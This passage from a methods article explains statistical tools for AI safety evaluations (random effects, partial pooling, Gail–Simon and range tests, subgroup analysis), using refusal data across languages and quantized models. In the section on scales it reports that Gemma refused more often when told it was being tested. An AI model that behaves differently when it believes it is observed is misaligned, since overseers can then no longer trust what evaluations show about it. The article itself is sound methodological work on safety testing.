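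Rice and Hansen apply this view to the rosiglitazone trials. They argue that the trials' true odds ratios are neither randomly sampled nor equal. They point out that the conclusions of ordinary clinical trials are also about the patients enrolled. Other statisticians had argued that the same data needed random effects.

The two views give nearly the same average for Kannada but very different intervals, because they answer different questions.

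| What the interval is about | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of these four models | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.29 |
| Mean of a population of models | 0.98 | 0.38 to 2.5 |
| The same mean, with the Hartung–Knapp correction | 0.98 | 0.17 to 5.7 |
| True effect in one new model | – | 0.035 to 27 |

The first interval is narrow because it covers only repeat tests of the same four models, so it leaves out the variation from drawing new ones. Presenting it as evidence about language models in general would be a mistake. The last interval applies to other models if the premises hold, but it is so wide that the practical advice is to test the new model.

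The fixed-effects view suits most safety decisions, since companies deploy particular models and can usually test them, but it does not forecast how new models will behave. A regulator writing a rule for models that do not yet exist has to generalise, and a random-effects model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Those assumptions might be reasonable with 30 models from many unrelated developers, but they are not reasonable with four models from three families.

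### Random intercepts and random slopes

Many evaluation papers report "a mixed-effects model with a random effect for model". That phrase leaves out the most important detail. A regression for the Kannada data could take the form

log odds of refusal = *α* + *aᵢ* + (*β* + *bᵢ*) × (1 for Kannada, 0 for English).

The random intercept *aᵢ* gives model *i* its own baseline refusal rate. The random slope *bᵢ* lets the effect of Kannada differ between models, and tau² is the variance of *bᵢ*. Software fits a random slope only if the researcher specifies one, and leaving it out assumes that tau² is zero.

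A regression with random intercepts only for the four AI models would give nearly the same result as the main-effects regression, an odds ratio of about 0.86 with an interval of roughly 0.69 to 1.09. Adding random slopes would move the estimate close to the random-effects result of 0.98 and make the interval much wider. Four AI models are barely enough to estimate the variance of the slopes, and the software may estimate it as zero or fail to converge. Estimating a separate effect for each AI model is then safer.

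*The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a paper on defence testing, calls the random-intercept model the simplest mixed-effects model. This model accounts for differences between days of testing while letting the results apply beyond those days. That is enough for estimating a system's average performance. But when testing whether a new component helps, only a random slope can account for the component helping on some days and hurting on others.

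Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell words they generated from words a user supplied. The main regression for their delayed test covered 72,000 responses and had a random intercept for each simulated conversation. The odds of a correct answer were 2.57 times as high for the user's words as for the model's own, with an interval from 2.48 to 2.66. The interval is narrow because there were thousands of conversations, but they came from only six models. Four of the six were Gemma 3 models, in two sizes, each with an ordinary version and a version trained to tolerate compression.

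In an earlier experiment, splitting the task over several conversation turns improved the accuracy of three of the six models, left one at its ceiling and made two worse. In the delayed test, telling the models whether their answers were right led Gemma-3-12B to swap its two answers systematically. Including a random intercept for each conversation does not make the interval account for how differently a seventh model might respond.

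### Crossed effects for models and prompts

Prompts can have random effects too. They are crossed with those of the models, because every model answers every prompt. Each prompt then has an intercept, which describes how readily models refuse it, and a slope, which describes how much its translation into Kannada changes this. With *k* models and *n* prompts, the variance of the average effect is approximately

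(variance of model slopes)/*k* + (variance of prompt slopes)/*n* + (remaining noise)/(*kn*).

Adding prompts reduces the second and third terms but not the first, which is why even unlimited prompts barely narrowed the prediction interval. A regression with random effects for prompts alone omits the first term, so it can give a very narrow confidence interval for an average over a handful of models.

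Zhang and colleagues' model has this crossed structure. The probability of a safe response depends on the configuration's general robustness and on the difficulty of the prompt and the language. The model also includes a term for each combination of prompt and language, which can capture the effect of a bad translation, and one for each combination of configuration and language, which acts as a random slope. Outside English, the configuration-by-language term was mostly negative for GPT and Claude, meaning less safe than in English, and positive for Grok and DeepSeek. A regression without that term would have averaged the two groups together.

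In work for NIST, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes these regressions, and test them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Their analysis treats the questions, but not the models, as a sample from a wider population, so the results do not extend to untested models.

According to NIST, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. They also showed that two reasoning tasks with the same average score, about 83%, varied in different ways. AI models' performance varied more from question to question on the task about tables, while their repeated answers to the same question varied more on the task about logical fallacies. The same analysis could separate differences between AI models from differences between prompts in a refusal test.

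### Partial pooling

Random-effects models can also improve the estimates for individual models. Each estimate moves some way towards the mean, and noisier estimates move further:

new estimate = (1 − *Bᵢ*) × *yᵢ* + *Bᵢ* × mean, with *Bᵢ* = *vᵢ*/(*vᵢ* + tau²).

Statisticians call this partial pooling, a compromise between one shared effect and completely separate ones. The movement towards the mean is called shrinkage. The last column below assumes that a test with about 20 prompts produced the same odds ratios and tau².

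| Model | Measured odds ratio | After partial pooling, 199 prompts | After partial pooling, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.17 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

If the models are exchangeable, partial pooling reduces the average error, because extreme results from small samples are often partly luck. But if a change has made one model much less safe, partial pooling will also understate that effect. *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* therefore separately checked how well its intervals performed for the trial with the largest effect. A safety report that uses partial pooling should show the raw effects next to the adjusted ones.

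Bayesian hierarchical models apply partial pooling at several levels at once, for example to models within developers and to prompts within topics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible different values were before the data came in, and uses the data to update it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models, and recommends the framework particularly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

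In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two rates, so the larger set no longer dominates, but the estimate still doesn't describe how the model performs on either kind of question.

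Another analysis, by Luettgau and colleagues, has the equivalent of random slopes. It measures how reasoning effort affected models' success on 165 tasks for AI agents, and lets the effect differ by model and task difficulty. Of the four models, only OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini ran at more than one level of effort, so anything the analysis implies about the effect on the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, comes from its assumptions.

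With few models, the prior for the spread of effects can determine the result, so anyone looking for opposite-direction effects needs a prior that allows for them. Several of Luettgau and colleagues' examples use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation (tau) below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Applied to the Kannada effects, whose tau is 0.93, this prior would lower the most probable tau to about 0.3 and shrink Gemma's odds ratio from 5.2 to about 2. Luettgau and colleagues did not choose the prior for such data, and they advise users to check what their priors imply before fitting a model.

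*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this software with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate for an unusual model. Some of it comes automatically from shrinkage, since a strong prior gives similar answers whatever the data show.

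### One difference per model in Lumen-bench

*Lumen-bench* uses a simpler method to avoid treating repeated responses from the same model as separate models. It gave 30 models 108 harmful workplace requests in five languages, under varying social pressure and two system prompts, for 194,400 trials in all. To compare languages, it computes one difference per model on matched requests, so the sample size is 30.

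| Compared with English, ethical system prompt | Models with more harmful actions | Fewer | Tied | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 | 4 | 12 | 0.006 |
| Portuguese | 14 | 5 | 11 | 0.007 |
| Spanish | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.37 |
| Mandarin | 7 | 9 | 14 | 0.46 |

The *p*-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. Ranking limits the influence of extreme models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which would strongly affect an ordinary average because it took harmful actions in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi ones. The counts also show that even in Hindi, four models were safer than in English, which a mean would hide. However, the test treats the 30 differences as independent, and eight come from Qwen models, so the *p*-values are probably too small.

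The benchmark's regression, which gave the odds ratio of 11.47 for a neutral system prompt, has a separate intercept for each model but one shared slope. Clustering by model gives a standard error of about 0.29 for the log odds ratio, while treating all the responses as independent would give roughly 0.02.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in any trial, so the regression could not estimate their intercepts and dropped them. Random intercepts would have kept these models in by partial pooling, although a model that never fails adds little information about an odds ratio. The comparison of languages does include them, as ties. The regression's odds ratio of 11.47 was therefore estimated without the three safest models in the panel, all of which are expensive and closed.

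## Testing whether effects differ in direction

In *Lumen-bench*, 14 of the 30 models took more harmful actions in Hindi than in English, and four took fewer. Those four may really be safer in Hindi, or their results may be due to chance. The heterogeneity tests described so far cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they detect any difference between effects, even if only in size. A few other tests check specifically for effects in opposite directions.

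### Differences in size and differences in sign

In 1982 the statistician Richard Peto distinguished two kinds of interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the effects differ in size but share a sign, while in a qualitative one they have opposite signs. According to *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014), Peto considered quantitative interactions common and unimportant, and qualitative ones less likely but important. That expectation comes from medicine, where patients share most of their biology. Developers train AI models in different ways, so opposite effects may be more common among them.

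An ordinary interaction test, such as Q or Breslow–Day, cannot distinguish effects that differ in direction from effects that differ only in size, because its null hypothesis is that all the effects are equal. This is why Q stayed the same earlier when all four Kannada effects were shifted above zero.

Quantitative interactions can matter too. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) gives the example of a treatment that helps five of ten groups of patients and does nothing for the other five.

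### The Gail–Simon test

The best-known test for opposite directions comes from Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*. Its null hypothesis is that no two effects have opposite signs, so they are either all zero or above, or all zero or below. To carry it out, one divides each effect by its standard error and squares the result. For Kannada against English, this gives:

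| Model | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +1.64 | 0.32 | +5.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.88 | 0.23 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.49 | 0.22 | −2.2 | 4.8 |
| Sarvam-M | −0.29 | 0.25 | −1.1 | 1.3 |

The next step is to add up the squares separately for each direction. The positive sum is 26.6, all of it from Gemma, and the negative sum is 20.2. The test statistic is the smaller of the two, because a large sum in one direction can occur even when every effect has the same sign. With four strata the 5% critical value is 5.43, so 20.2 is strong evidence that Kannada raises refusals in some of these models and lowers them in others (*p* = 0.00004).

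The critical value comes from the situation in which a false alarm is most likely. One model has a huge positive effect and the other three have none. The positive sum is then certain to be large, and the test gives a false alarm whenever chance makes the negative sum large as well. Each of the three models without an effect falls below zero half the time, like a coin toss. If *h* of them do, their squares add up to a chi-squared variable with *h* degrees of freedom. For a statistic *s*, this gives

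*p* = (3/8) × P(χ²₁ > *s*) + (3/8) × P(χ²₂ > *s*) + (1/8) × P(χ²₃ > *s*).

Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* provides a short R function that applies the same formula to any number of strata. The critical value rises from 2.71 for two strata to 10.99 for ten.

The formula assumes independent estimates, but all four models answered the same 199 prompts. If the chance errors of the three models without an effect were perfectly correlated, they would all fall below zero together, and the critical value would rise to about 8.1, still far below 20.2. The standard errors, however, are too large because they ignore the pairing of prompts. With the correlation of 0.45 mentioned earlier, the smaller sum would rise to about 36.

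Cut-off responses are a more serious concern because they could create false decreases. Without Qwen2.5-72B, which had the most cut-off responses, the smaller sum is 15.4, above the critical value of 4.23 for three strata. Garg and colleagues report that 7.4% of Qwen3-32B's Kannada responses across all five cues were also cut off. If the share was similar for the plain cue, and all of those responses would have been refusals that the judge missed, cut-offs would explain about 7 of the model's 17 lost points.

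An error shared by all the models affects a test of direction more than a test of heterogeneity. If an awkward Kannada cue lowered every model's refusal rate equally, the differences between models would stay the same, but every effect would shift in the negative direction. Going by the measured effects, this error would have to exceed 17 points for Kannada to have actually raised refusals in all four models.

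A developer may only want to know whether a change made any model less safe. The SAS statistics manual page *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* describes one-sided versions of the test that can answer this. One version uses only the negative sum to test the hypothesis that no effect is below zero. For Kannada, that sum is again 20.2, above the critical value of 6.50. SAS uses risk differences instead of log odds ratios. With risk differences, the two sums would be 33.1 and 21.3.

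### The range test

Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, proposed the range test, an alternative that uses only the largest and smallest standardised effects. It rejects the null hypothesis if the largest is above a critical value and the smallest is below minus that value. For four strata the critical value is 2.12, which allows for having searched through four models for the extremes. The Kannada effects run from −3.8 to +5.2, so this test also finds opposite directions (*p* = 0.0003).

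Shared prompts are less of a problem for the range test. When the models' errors tend to move together, the lowest estimate among several models with no effect is less likely to pass the critical value, so false alarms are rarer.

Piantadosi and Gail argued that their range test should be more powerful than the Gail–Simon test when a treatment harms only a few groups, and less powerful when it harms several and helps several. The difference can matter when many models are tested. Suppose a change lowers refusals in one model, from a starting rate of 78%, and clearly raises them in all the others. With 199 prompts and four models, the Gail–Simon test has an even chance of detecting a fall of about 10 points, and the range test a fall of about 9. With ten models, the fall has to be about 15 points for the Gail–Simon test and 11 for the range test.

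### Low power

Both tests often miss real differences in direction. Boos and colleagues explain that the Gail–Simon test needs strong evidence from the strata whose effects go in the less common direction, so it cannot be more powerful than the best test on those strata alone. They imagine a trial in ten hospitals, large enough to detect the average benefit 80% of the time. At two hospitals the treatment causes harm equal in size to the average benefit, and at the other eight the benefit is 1.5 times the average. The test would detect the opposite directions at most 35% of the time. With only one harmful hospital, that limit falls to 22%.

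In a still worse case from their simulations, with one pattern of effects across five groups of patients, ordinary tests detected the average effect in 94% of runs and an interaction in 77%. The Gail–Simon test detected opposite directions in only 4% of runs, below its permitted rate of false alarms, and the range test in 8%. Statisticians call a test biased if it can reject a false hypothesis less often than that permitted rate. The review *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both tests as biased and not very powerful. They do much better when effects are large in both directions, as in Kannada. In a simulated case of that kind, their power was 76% and 82%, respectively.

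Boos and colleagues warn against concluding that differences are unimportant after finding a significant interaction but failing to find a qualitative one. In an AI evaluation of ordinary size, researchers who drew that conclusion could miss a model whose refusal rate had fallen by 10 percentage points.

They propose estimating the size of the problem instead, by dividing the standard deviation of the true effects by the absolute value of their average. If the effects are normally distributed, about 2% of strata have an effect in the opposite direction to the average when this ratio is 0.5, and about 16% do when it is 1. For Kannada, a standard deviation (tau) of 0.93 and an average of −0.02 imply that about half of all models would refuse more in Kannada and half less. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four models, but it is far more informative than a pooled odds ratio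 near 1.

### Opposite effects that are too small to matter

A real difference in sign can still be too small to matter. Bayman and colleagues analysed a trial with 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling during brain surgery improved recovery. With cooling, good outcomes rose from 57% to 69% among men and fell from 66% to 64% among women. The ordinary interaction test was significant (*p* = 0.03), but both tests for opposite directions gave *p*-values above 0.2, because a fall of 2 points could easily be chance.

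Their Bayesian method gives the probability that the directions really differ. It started at 16%, because they assumed in the prior that men and women respond similarly, and the data raised it to 64%. Bayman and colleagues then counted only effects of at least 10 points, the smallest difference they considered clinically meaningful. The probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other by at least that much was effectively zero.

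Safety researchers could set a similar margin before a test. In the range test, they would subtract it from the size of each effect before dividing by the standard error. With a margin of 5 points, the remainder is 4.4 standard errors for Gemma's rise and 2.7 for Qwen3-32B's fall, both above the cutoff of 2.12. With a margin of 10 points, the remainder for Qwen3-32B is 1.6, which is below the cutoff. The Kannada data therefore establish changes of more than 5 points in both directions, but not changes of more than 10 points in both.

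### Why counting signs is not a test

Counting how many models moved each way can't replace these calculations. If a change has no effect on any model, each measured effect will still be slightly above or below zero, and its sign will be as random as a coin toss. Six such models would show a mixture of signs 31 times in 32.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* shows how misleading such a count can be. Kadadekar investigated whether developers can skip safety tests on a compressed model if its answer quality has held up. The study covered 51 versions (checkpoints) of six small models from four families. Most used GGUF, a format with several levels of compression, and 11 used the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ. Within each model, Kadadekar correlated quality metrics with safety metrics across the checkpoints. For each of the 36 pairs of metrics, the correlation was positive in some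 models and negative in others.

Pure noise would produce about 35 such splits in 36 pairings. If the pairings were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all 36 would split. The pairings also overlap heavily, because they include the same metrics both as raw scores and as changes from a baseline. Even if the true correlation were +0.3 in every model, about 85% of pairings would split with seven checkpoints per model.

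Banterhearts' *Quality-Safety Correlation Under Quantization* (2026), the technical report behind the study, lists some of the individual correlations, including those of refusal rate with BERTScore and with coherence. BERTScore measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning, and coherence is a separate score for how well the parts of an answer fit together.

| Model | Checkpoints | BERTScore and refusals | Coherence and refusals |
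|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | −0.46 | −0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.57 | +0.35 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | −0.69 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | +0.94 | +0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
| Gail–Simon statistic (critical value 7.48) | | 5.6 | 9.0 |

The last row shows the results of the Gail–Simon test on the correlations, after a standard transformation that makes them roughly normal. The evidence for opposite directions is weak for BERTScore (*p* = 0.11) and stronger for coherence (*p* = 0.03), although coherence is one of many pairings and the approximation is rough with so few checkpoints. Counting signs doesn't distinguish the two pairings, and the counts are unstable. The signs for the BERTScore–refusal pairing split two to four in this table but three to three in the paper, so at least one model's sign differs between the two analyses.

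Kadadekar acknowledges that the count is only a directional screen and bases the main conclusion on stronger evidence. In nine compressed checkpoints, BERTScore fell by less than 2 points or rose, while refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Cases like this refute the rule that stable quality means stable safety, and they don't depend on comparing signs across models.

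Some of the nine falls are better supported than others. The refusal rates come from matching text patterns, and when an AI judge labelled the responses instead, two of the falls shrank to 3.6 points. Two others are from Mistral-7B, and the patterns miss most of its refusals because the wording is unusual. For the remaining five, the judge's labels still showed falls of 22 to 44 points. All five used AWQ or GPTQ, which Banterhearts ran on different software from the baselines, so the software may account for part of these falls.

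Using text patterns to detect refusals can also make effects appear to go in opposite directions when they do not. At the GGUF quantization level Q3_K_S, pattern matching showed refusals rising by 18.6 points in Llama-3.2-3B and falling by 13.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. By the AI judge's labels, refusals did not change in the 3B model and fell by 3.6 points in the 1B model. Tests of direction cannot correct for this, because the standard errors account for chance but not for mislabelled responses.

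Kadadekar calls the split in signs "a direct instance of Simpson's paradox", which is true only in the loose sense of the term. Under the strict definition, comparing only within models should change the result. But the pooled correlation between BERTScore and refusals is +0.12, and removing each model's average level leaves it at +0.15, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.46. This could come from opposite relationships that cancel or from no relationship at all.

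### Scales and ceilings

Whether one effect is larger than another can depend on the scale. Garg and colleagues measured how much more often Gemma refused harmful requests when told that it was being tested:

| Language | Refusals, plain cue (of 199) | Refusals, announced test (of 199) | Change, points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 143 (71.9%) | 175 (87.9%) | +16.1 | 2.9 |
| Kannada | 185 (93.0%) | 195 (98.0%) | +5.0 | 3.7 |

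The announcement had three times as large an effect in English as in Kannada when measured in points, but a larger effect in Kannada when measured in odds. The difference between the languages is nearly four standard errors in points but less than half a standard error in log-odds, so an interaction test would be highly significant on the points scale and not significant on the log-odds scale.

The cause is the ceiling at 100%, since Gemma gained 5 of the 7 points still available in Kannada. The ceiling also affects conclusions about whether the announcement makes a model more selective. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests in Kannada rose by 11 points, from 14.5% to 25.5%, so in points the announcement appears to have affected harmless requests more than harmful ones. The odds ratios, 2.0 for harmless requests and 3.7 for harmful ones, suggest the reverse. Both scales are valid. Points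 show how many responses changed, which matters to users, while odds make it easier to compare models with very different starting rates.

The sign of an effect within one stratum does not depend on the scale. If a model refuses more often in one condition than in the other, the risk difference is above 0, and the ratio of rates and the odds ratio are both above 1, because odds rise whenever the rate rises. Changing the scale can therefore remove a quantitative interaction, where effects differ only in size, but not a qualitative one, where they differ in direction.

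The strength of the evidence for a sign can still vary with the measure. Boos and colleagues list the effects in one of Gail and Simon's examples, a trial with four groups of patients. One group's effect was positive and three were negative, both for the share of patients free of disease after three years and for the logarithm of the relapse hazard, a measure of how quickly disease returns. The Gail–Simon statistic is 4.3 for the first measure (*p* = 0.09) and 6.5 for the second (*p* = 0.03), so only the second is significant. This may be partly because the hazard uses the timing of relapses as well as their number.

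The sign of an average can also depend on the scale. Suppose a second model's refusal rate fell from 60% to 50% while Gemma's rose from 93% to 98%. The average change would be −2.5 percentage points, but averaging the log odds ratios would give an odds ratio of 1.6, which looks like an improvement.

Ceiling effects also make it harder to detect effects in opposite directions among very safe models. A model that refuses 197 of 199 requests can gain at most two refusals, which no test could distinguish from chance, but a loss of 20 would be obvious. If most models in a panel start that high, a test can detect harm but hardly any benefit. Harder requests, which the models refuse less often at baseline, leave room for changes in both directions.

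## Subgroup analysis: explaining why models differ

Kannada raised refusals in Gemma and lowered them in the two Qwen models, but tests of direction do not explain why or show which other models would react like Gemma. To look for an explanation, researchers can use subgroup analysis, which sorts models into groups, such as open and closed, and compares the groups' average effects. They can also use meta-regression, which relates the effects to features of the models or conditions, including numerical ones such as model size. For a feature of the model, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many prompts it answered. Most safety evaluations cover too few models to support more than one explanation, and many cover too few to support any.

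### Explaining four effects

A meta-regression with one feature has the form

*yᵢ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*xᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is the measured effect in model *i*, *xᵢ* is the feature and *eᵢ* is sampling error. The term *uᵢ* covers whatever the feature leaves unexplained, and its variance is the remaining tau². If *xᵢ* is 1 for one kind of model and 0 for the other, *β*₁ is the difference between the average effects in the two kinds, so a subgroup analysis is a simple meta-regression.

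In the Kannada test, the obvious grouping is by developer, because both Qwen models refused less often. Comparing the Qwen models with the other two gives a *p*-value of about 0.30 if we include *uᵢ*, which allows true effects to differ within each group. Leaving out *uᵢ* lowers the *p*-value to about 0.00001, but it assumes that the models in each group share one true effect. The two non-Qwen models clearly do not, since Gemma has a log odds ratio of +1.64 and Sarvam-M has one of −0.29.

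Model size doesn't explain the differences any better. Each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the odds ratio by 0.57 in these data, but the 95% interval runs from 0.007 to 50. Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each feature in a meta-regression, so a panel of six models is too small to test even one feature.

With only a few models, a trait such as open weights can match the direction of an effect perfectly by chance. Suppose that a change makes three of six models safer and three less safe, and that three of the six have open weights. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, and in two of them the open models are exactly the three that improved or exactly the three that got worse. A perfect match would therefore occur by chance one time in ten. With eight models split evenly on both counts, it would occur about 3% of the time.

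Researchers can also choose among many features, such as developer, release date, size and reasoning ability. If they tried five unrelated features that each split the six models in half, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 41%.

### Significant in one group but not in another

Many claims about subgroups come from comparing two *p*-values. In Kannada, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell by 10.1 points, which is statistically significant, while Sarvam-M's fell by 4.5 points, which is not. But the difference between the two falls is 5.5 points, with an interval from −6 to +17, so the data do not show that the models responded differently, let alone that Sarvam-M's training on Indian languages protected it.

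Comparing the effects in two subgroups needs its own test, which divides the difference between the effects by the standard error of that difference. Cochrane requires its reviewers to use a formal test when they compare subgroups and have enough studies for the test to be meaningful.

Ignoring this rule has affected medical care. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A subgroup analysis suggested that women did not benefit, although only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US drug regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

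### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut deaths within a month by 23%. To show how unreliable subgroups can be, the researchers divided the patients by astrological sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results and put those together. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths:

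| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin appeared useless for Libras and Geminis but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, and the 12 signs were equally common, it would by chance appear useless or harmful in at least one sign about 55% of the time.

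An interaction test, which compares the two subgroups' effects directly, would not have exposed the mistake. The original report, as quoted in SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, found that aspirin increased deaths by 9% for the two signs and reduced them by 28% for the others. An interaction test on these figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.003. However, the researchers picked the two signs after seeing the results, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs from 12. Multiplying 0.003 by 66 to correct for this gives about 0.2, which is not statistically significant. An interaction test is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't account for how researchers chose the groups.

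Peto advises doctors to rely mainly on the overall result and give little weight to the results in each subgroup. This makes sense for the star signs in ISIS-2, because each subgroup included only about 150 deaths and star signs have no plausible connection with aspirin. It is poor advice for individual AI models, because researchers can test each one on thousands of prompts. Gemma's increase in Kannada, for example, is more than five standard errors from zero. Peto's caution does apply to explanations of why Gemma differs, because the evidence for them depends on how many models were tested rather than how many prompts each one received.

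### When researchers followed up promising subgroups

*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five stroke treatments that showed no overall benefit but looked promising in one subgroup. Researchers then ran a second trial of each treatment in patients of that kind. Four of these trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth stopped early for futility and remains unpublished.

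Four of the five original trials had reported significant interactions, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.033. One tested glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in 4,011 patients. Among the 271 treated within six hours, the drug roughly halved the odds of a worse outcome (odds ratio 0.51, interval 0.32 to 0.80). Animal studies and a small earlier trial also supported early treatment. But a second trial, with 1,149 patients, gave an odds ratio of 1.25 (interval 0.97 to 1.60), which points towards harm.

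Bath and colleagues note that the first trial had tested 15 subgroups. Even if no subgroup mattered, 15 independent tests would have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant interaction. Their examples are not a systematic sample and so do not establish how often such findings fail, but Bath and colleagues know of no individual stroke trial in which following up a subgroup this way succeeded.

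### Features that go together

A difference between two kinds of model can be real but attributed to the wrong feature. Closed models tend to be larger than open ones, and their developers often add filters and train them on more languages. If closed models respond differently to a change, any of these features could be responsible. A regression can separate their effects only if the panel includes models that break the pattern, such as small closed models or large open ones. A panel of six models will usually include at most one or two of these, so the regression's result will depend on them.

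Comparisons within a model avoid much of this problem. If researchers test the same model before and after one stage of training, its developer, size and architecture stay the same. In medical statistics, *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* similarly warns of bias when an analysis mixes differences between patients in the same trial with differences between trials. For example, a treatment might look better for older patients only because the trials with older patients also used a higher dose.

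### Criteria for a credible explanation

In 2020, Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published ICEMAN, an instrument for judging the credibility of claims that an effect differs between subgroups. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists the first questions for a single trial: whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference in advance, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Other questions cover how many features were tested and whether cut-offs were arbitrary. For meta-analyses, ICEMAN also rates claims as more credible when they rest on comparisons within trials and random-effects models.

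Most of these criteria carry over to AI evaluations with small changes. The last row is an addition for small panels.

| Medical criterion | Version for AI evaluations |
|---|---|
| Researchers predicted the direction | Register the feature and the direction before running the models |
| Earlier evidence supports the difference | Repeat the comparison on models that played no part in suggesting it |
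| An interaction test makes chance unlikely | Test the difference directly, and count models rather than prompts |
| Researchers tested few features | Report every feature and grouping tried, and correct for their number |
| The comparison is within trials | Prefer features that vary within one model, such as its language or training stage |
| Researchers avoided arbitrary cut-offs | Use the number of parameters, not "small" and "large" |
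| – | Check that the result survives leaving out any one model |

Ruling out chance as the explanation for a subgroup difference takes strong evidence. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review of mosquito nets, used ICEMAN and rated chance "a very likely explanation" for a subgroup difference with a *p*-value of 0.05. It adds that the tool is not meant to rule out a true difference.

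The greatest advantage of AI evaluation over clinical research is easier replication. A second stroke trial takes years and needs hundreds or thousands of patients, but researchers can often run a safety test on ten new models within days. They can also divide a large panel of models in advance, search for explanations in one half and test the best one on the other. Where possible, the models in the second half should come from different developers than those in the first.

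### A safety instruction in English and Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports an unusually stark reversal. In each simulation, ten agents running on the same language model played residents of a closed facility, where scripted events escalated to sexual coercion. The number of agents instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people ranged from none to all ten. Fukui scored each group on a "collective pathology" index, which rises with sexual content and with text marked as private thought, and falls with protective language. A program counted these by matching keywords and punctuation.

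The first experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, with 15 runs for each combination of language and number of instructed agents. Fukui compared groups in which every agent had the instruction with groups in which none did. The effect size was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual runs. The index fell in English (*g* = −1.84) and rose in Japanese (*g* = +0.77, interval 0.06 to 1.92, *p* = 0.038).

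A direct test supports a difference between the languages, with the two changes about 4.7 standard errors apart based on the published averages and standard deviations. The evidence that the changes have opposite signs is weaker because it depends on the smaller Japanese effect. With only two subgroups, the Gail–Simon test gives half the *p*-value of the weaker effect, or about 0.02. Fukui's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, with plans filed in advance, but the methods section describes this one as exploratory. The reversal was unexpected, and none of the four hypotheses from the pilot study was supported.

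#### Sixteen languages

Fukui then ran Llama in 16 languages. With the instruction, the index rose in eight, with the largest increases in Dutch (+1.87), Italian (+1.52) and French (+1.23). It fell in the other eight, with the largest drops in English (−2.49), Russian (−1.83) and Turkish (−1.64). The average change over all 16 is −0.10, which is far from each of those six. If runs varied about as much as in the first experiment, each change has a standard error of roughly 0.6, so these six are the only ones more than two standard errors from zero. The figures for English and Japanese match numbers from the first experiment to two decimals, so they may not be new measurements.

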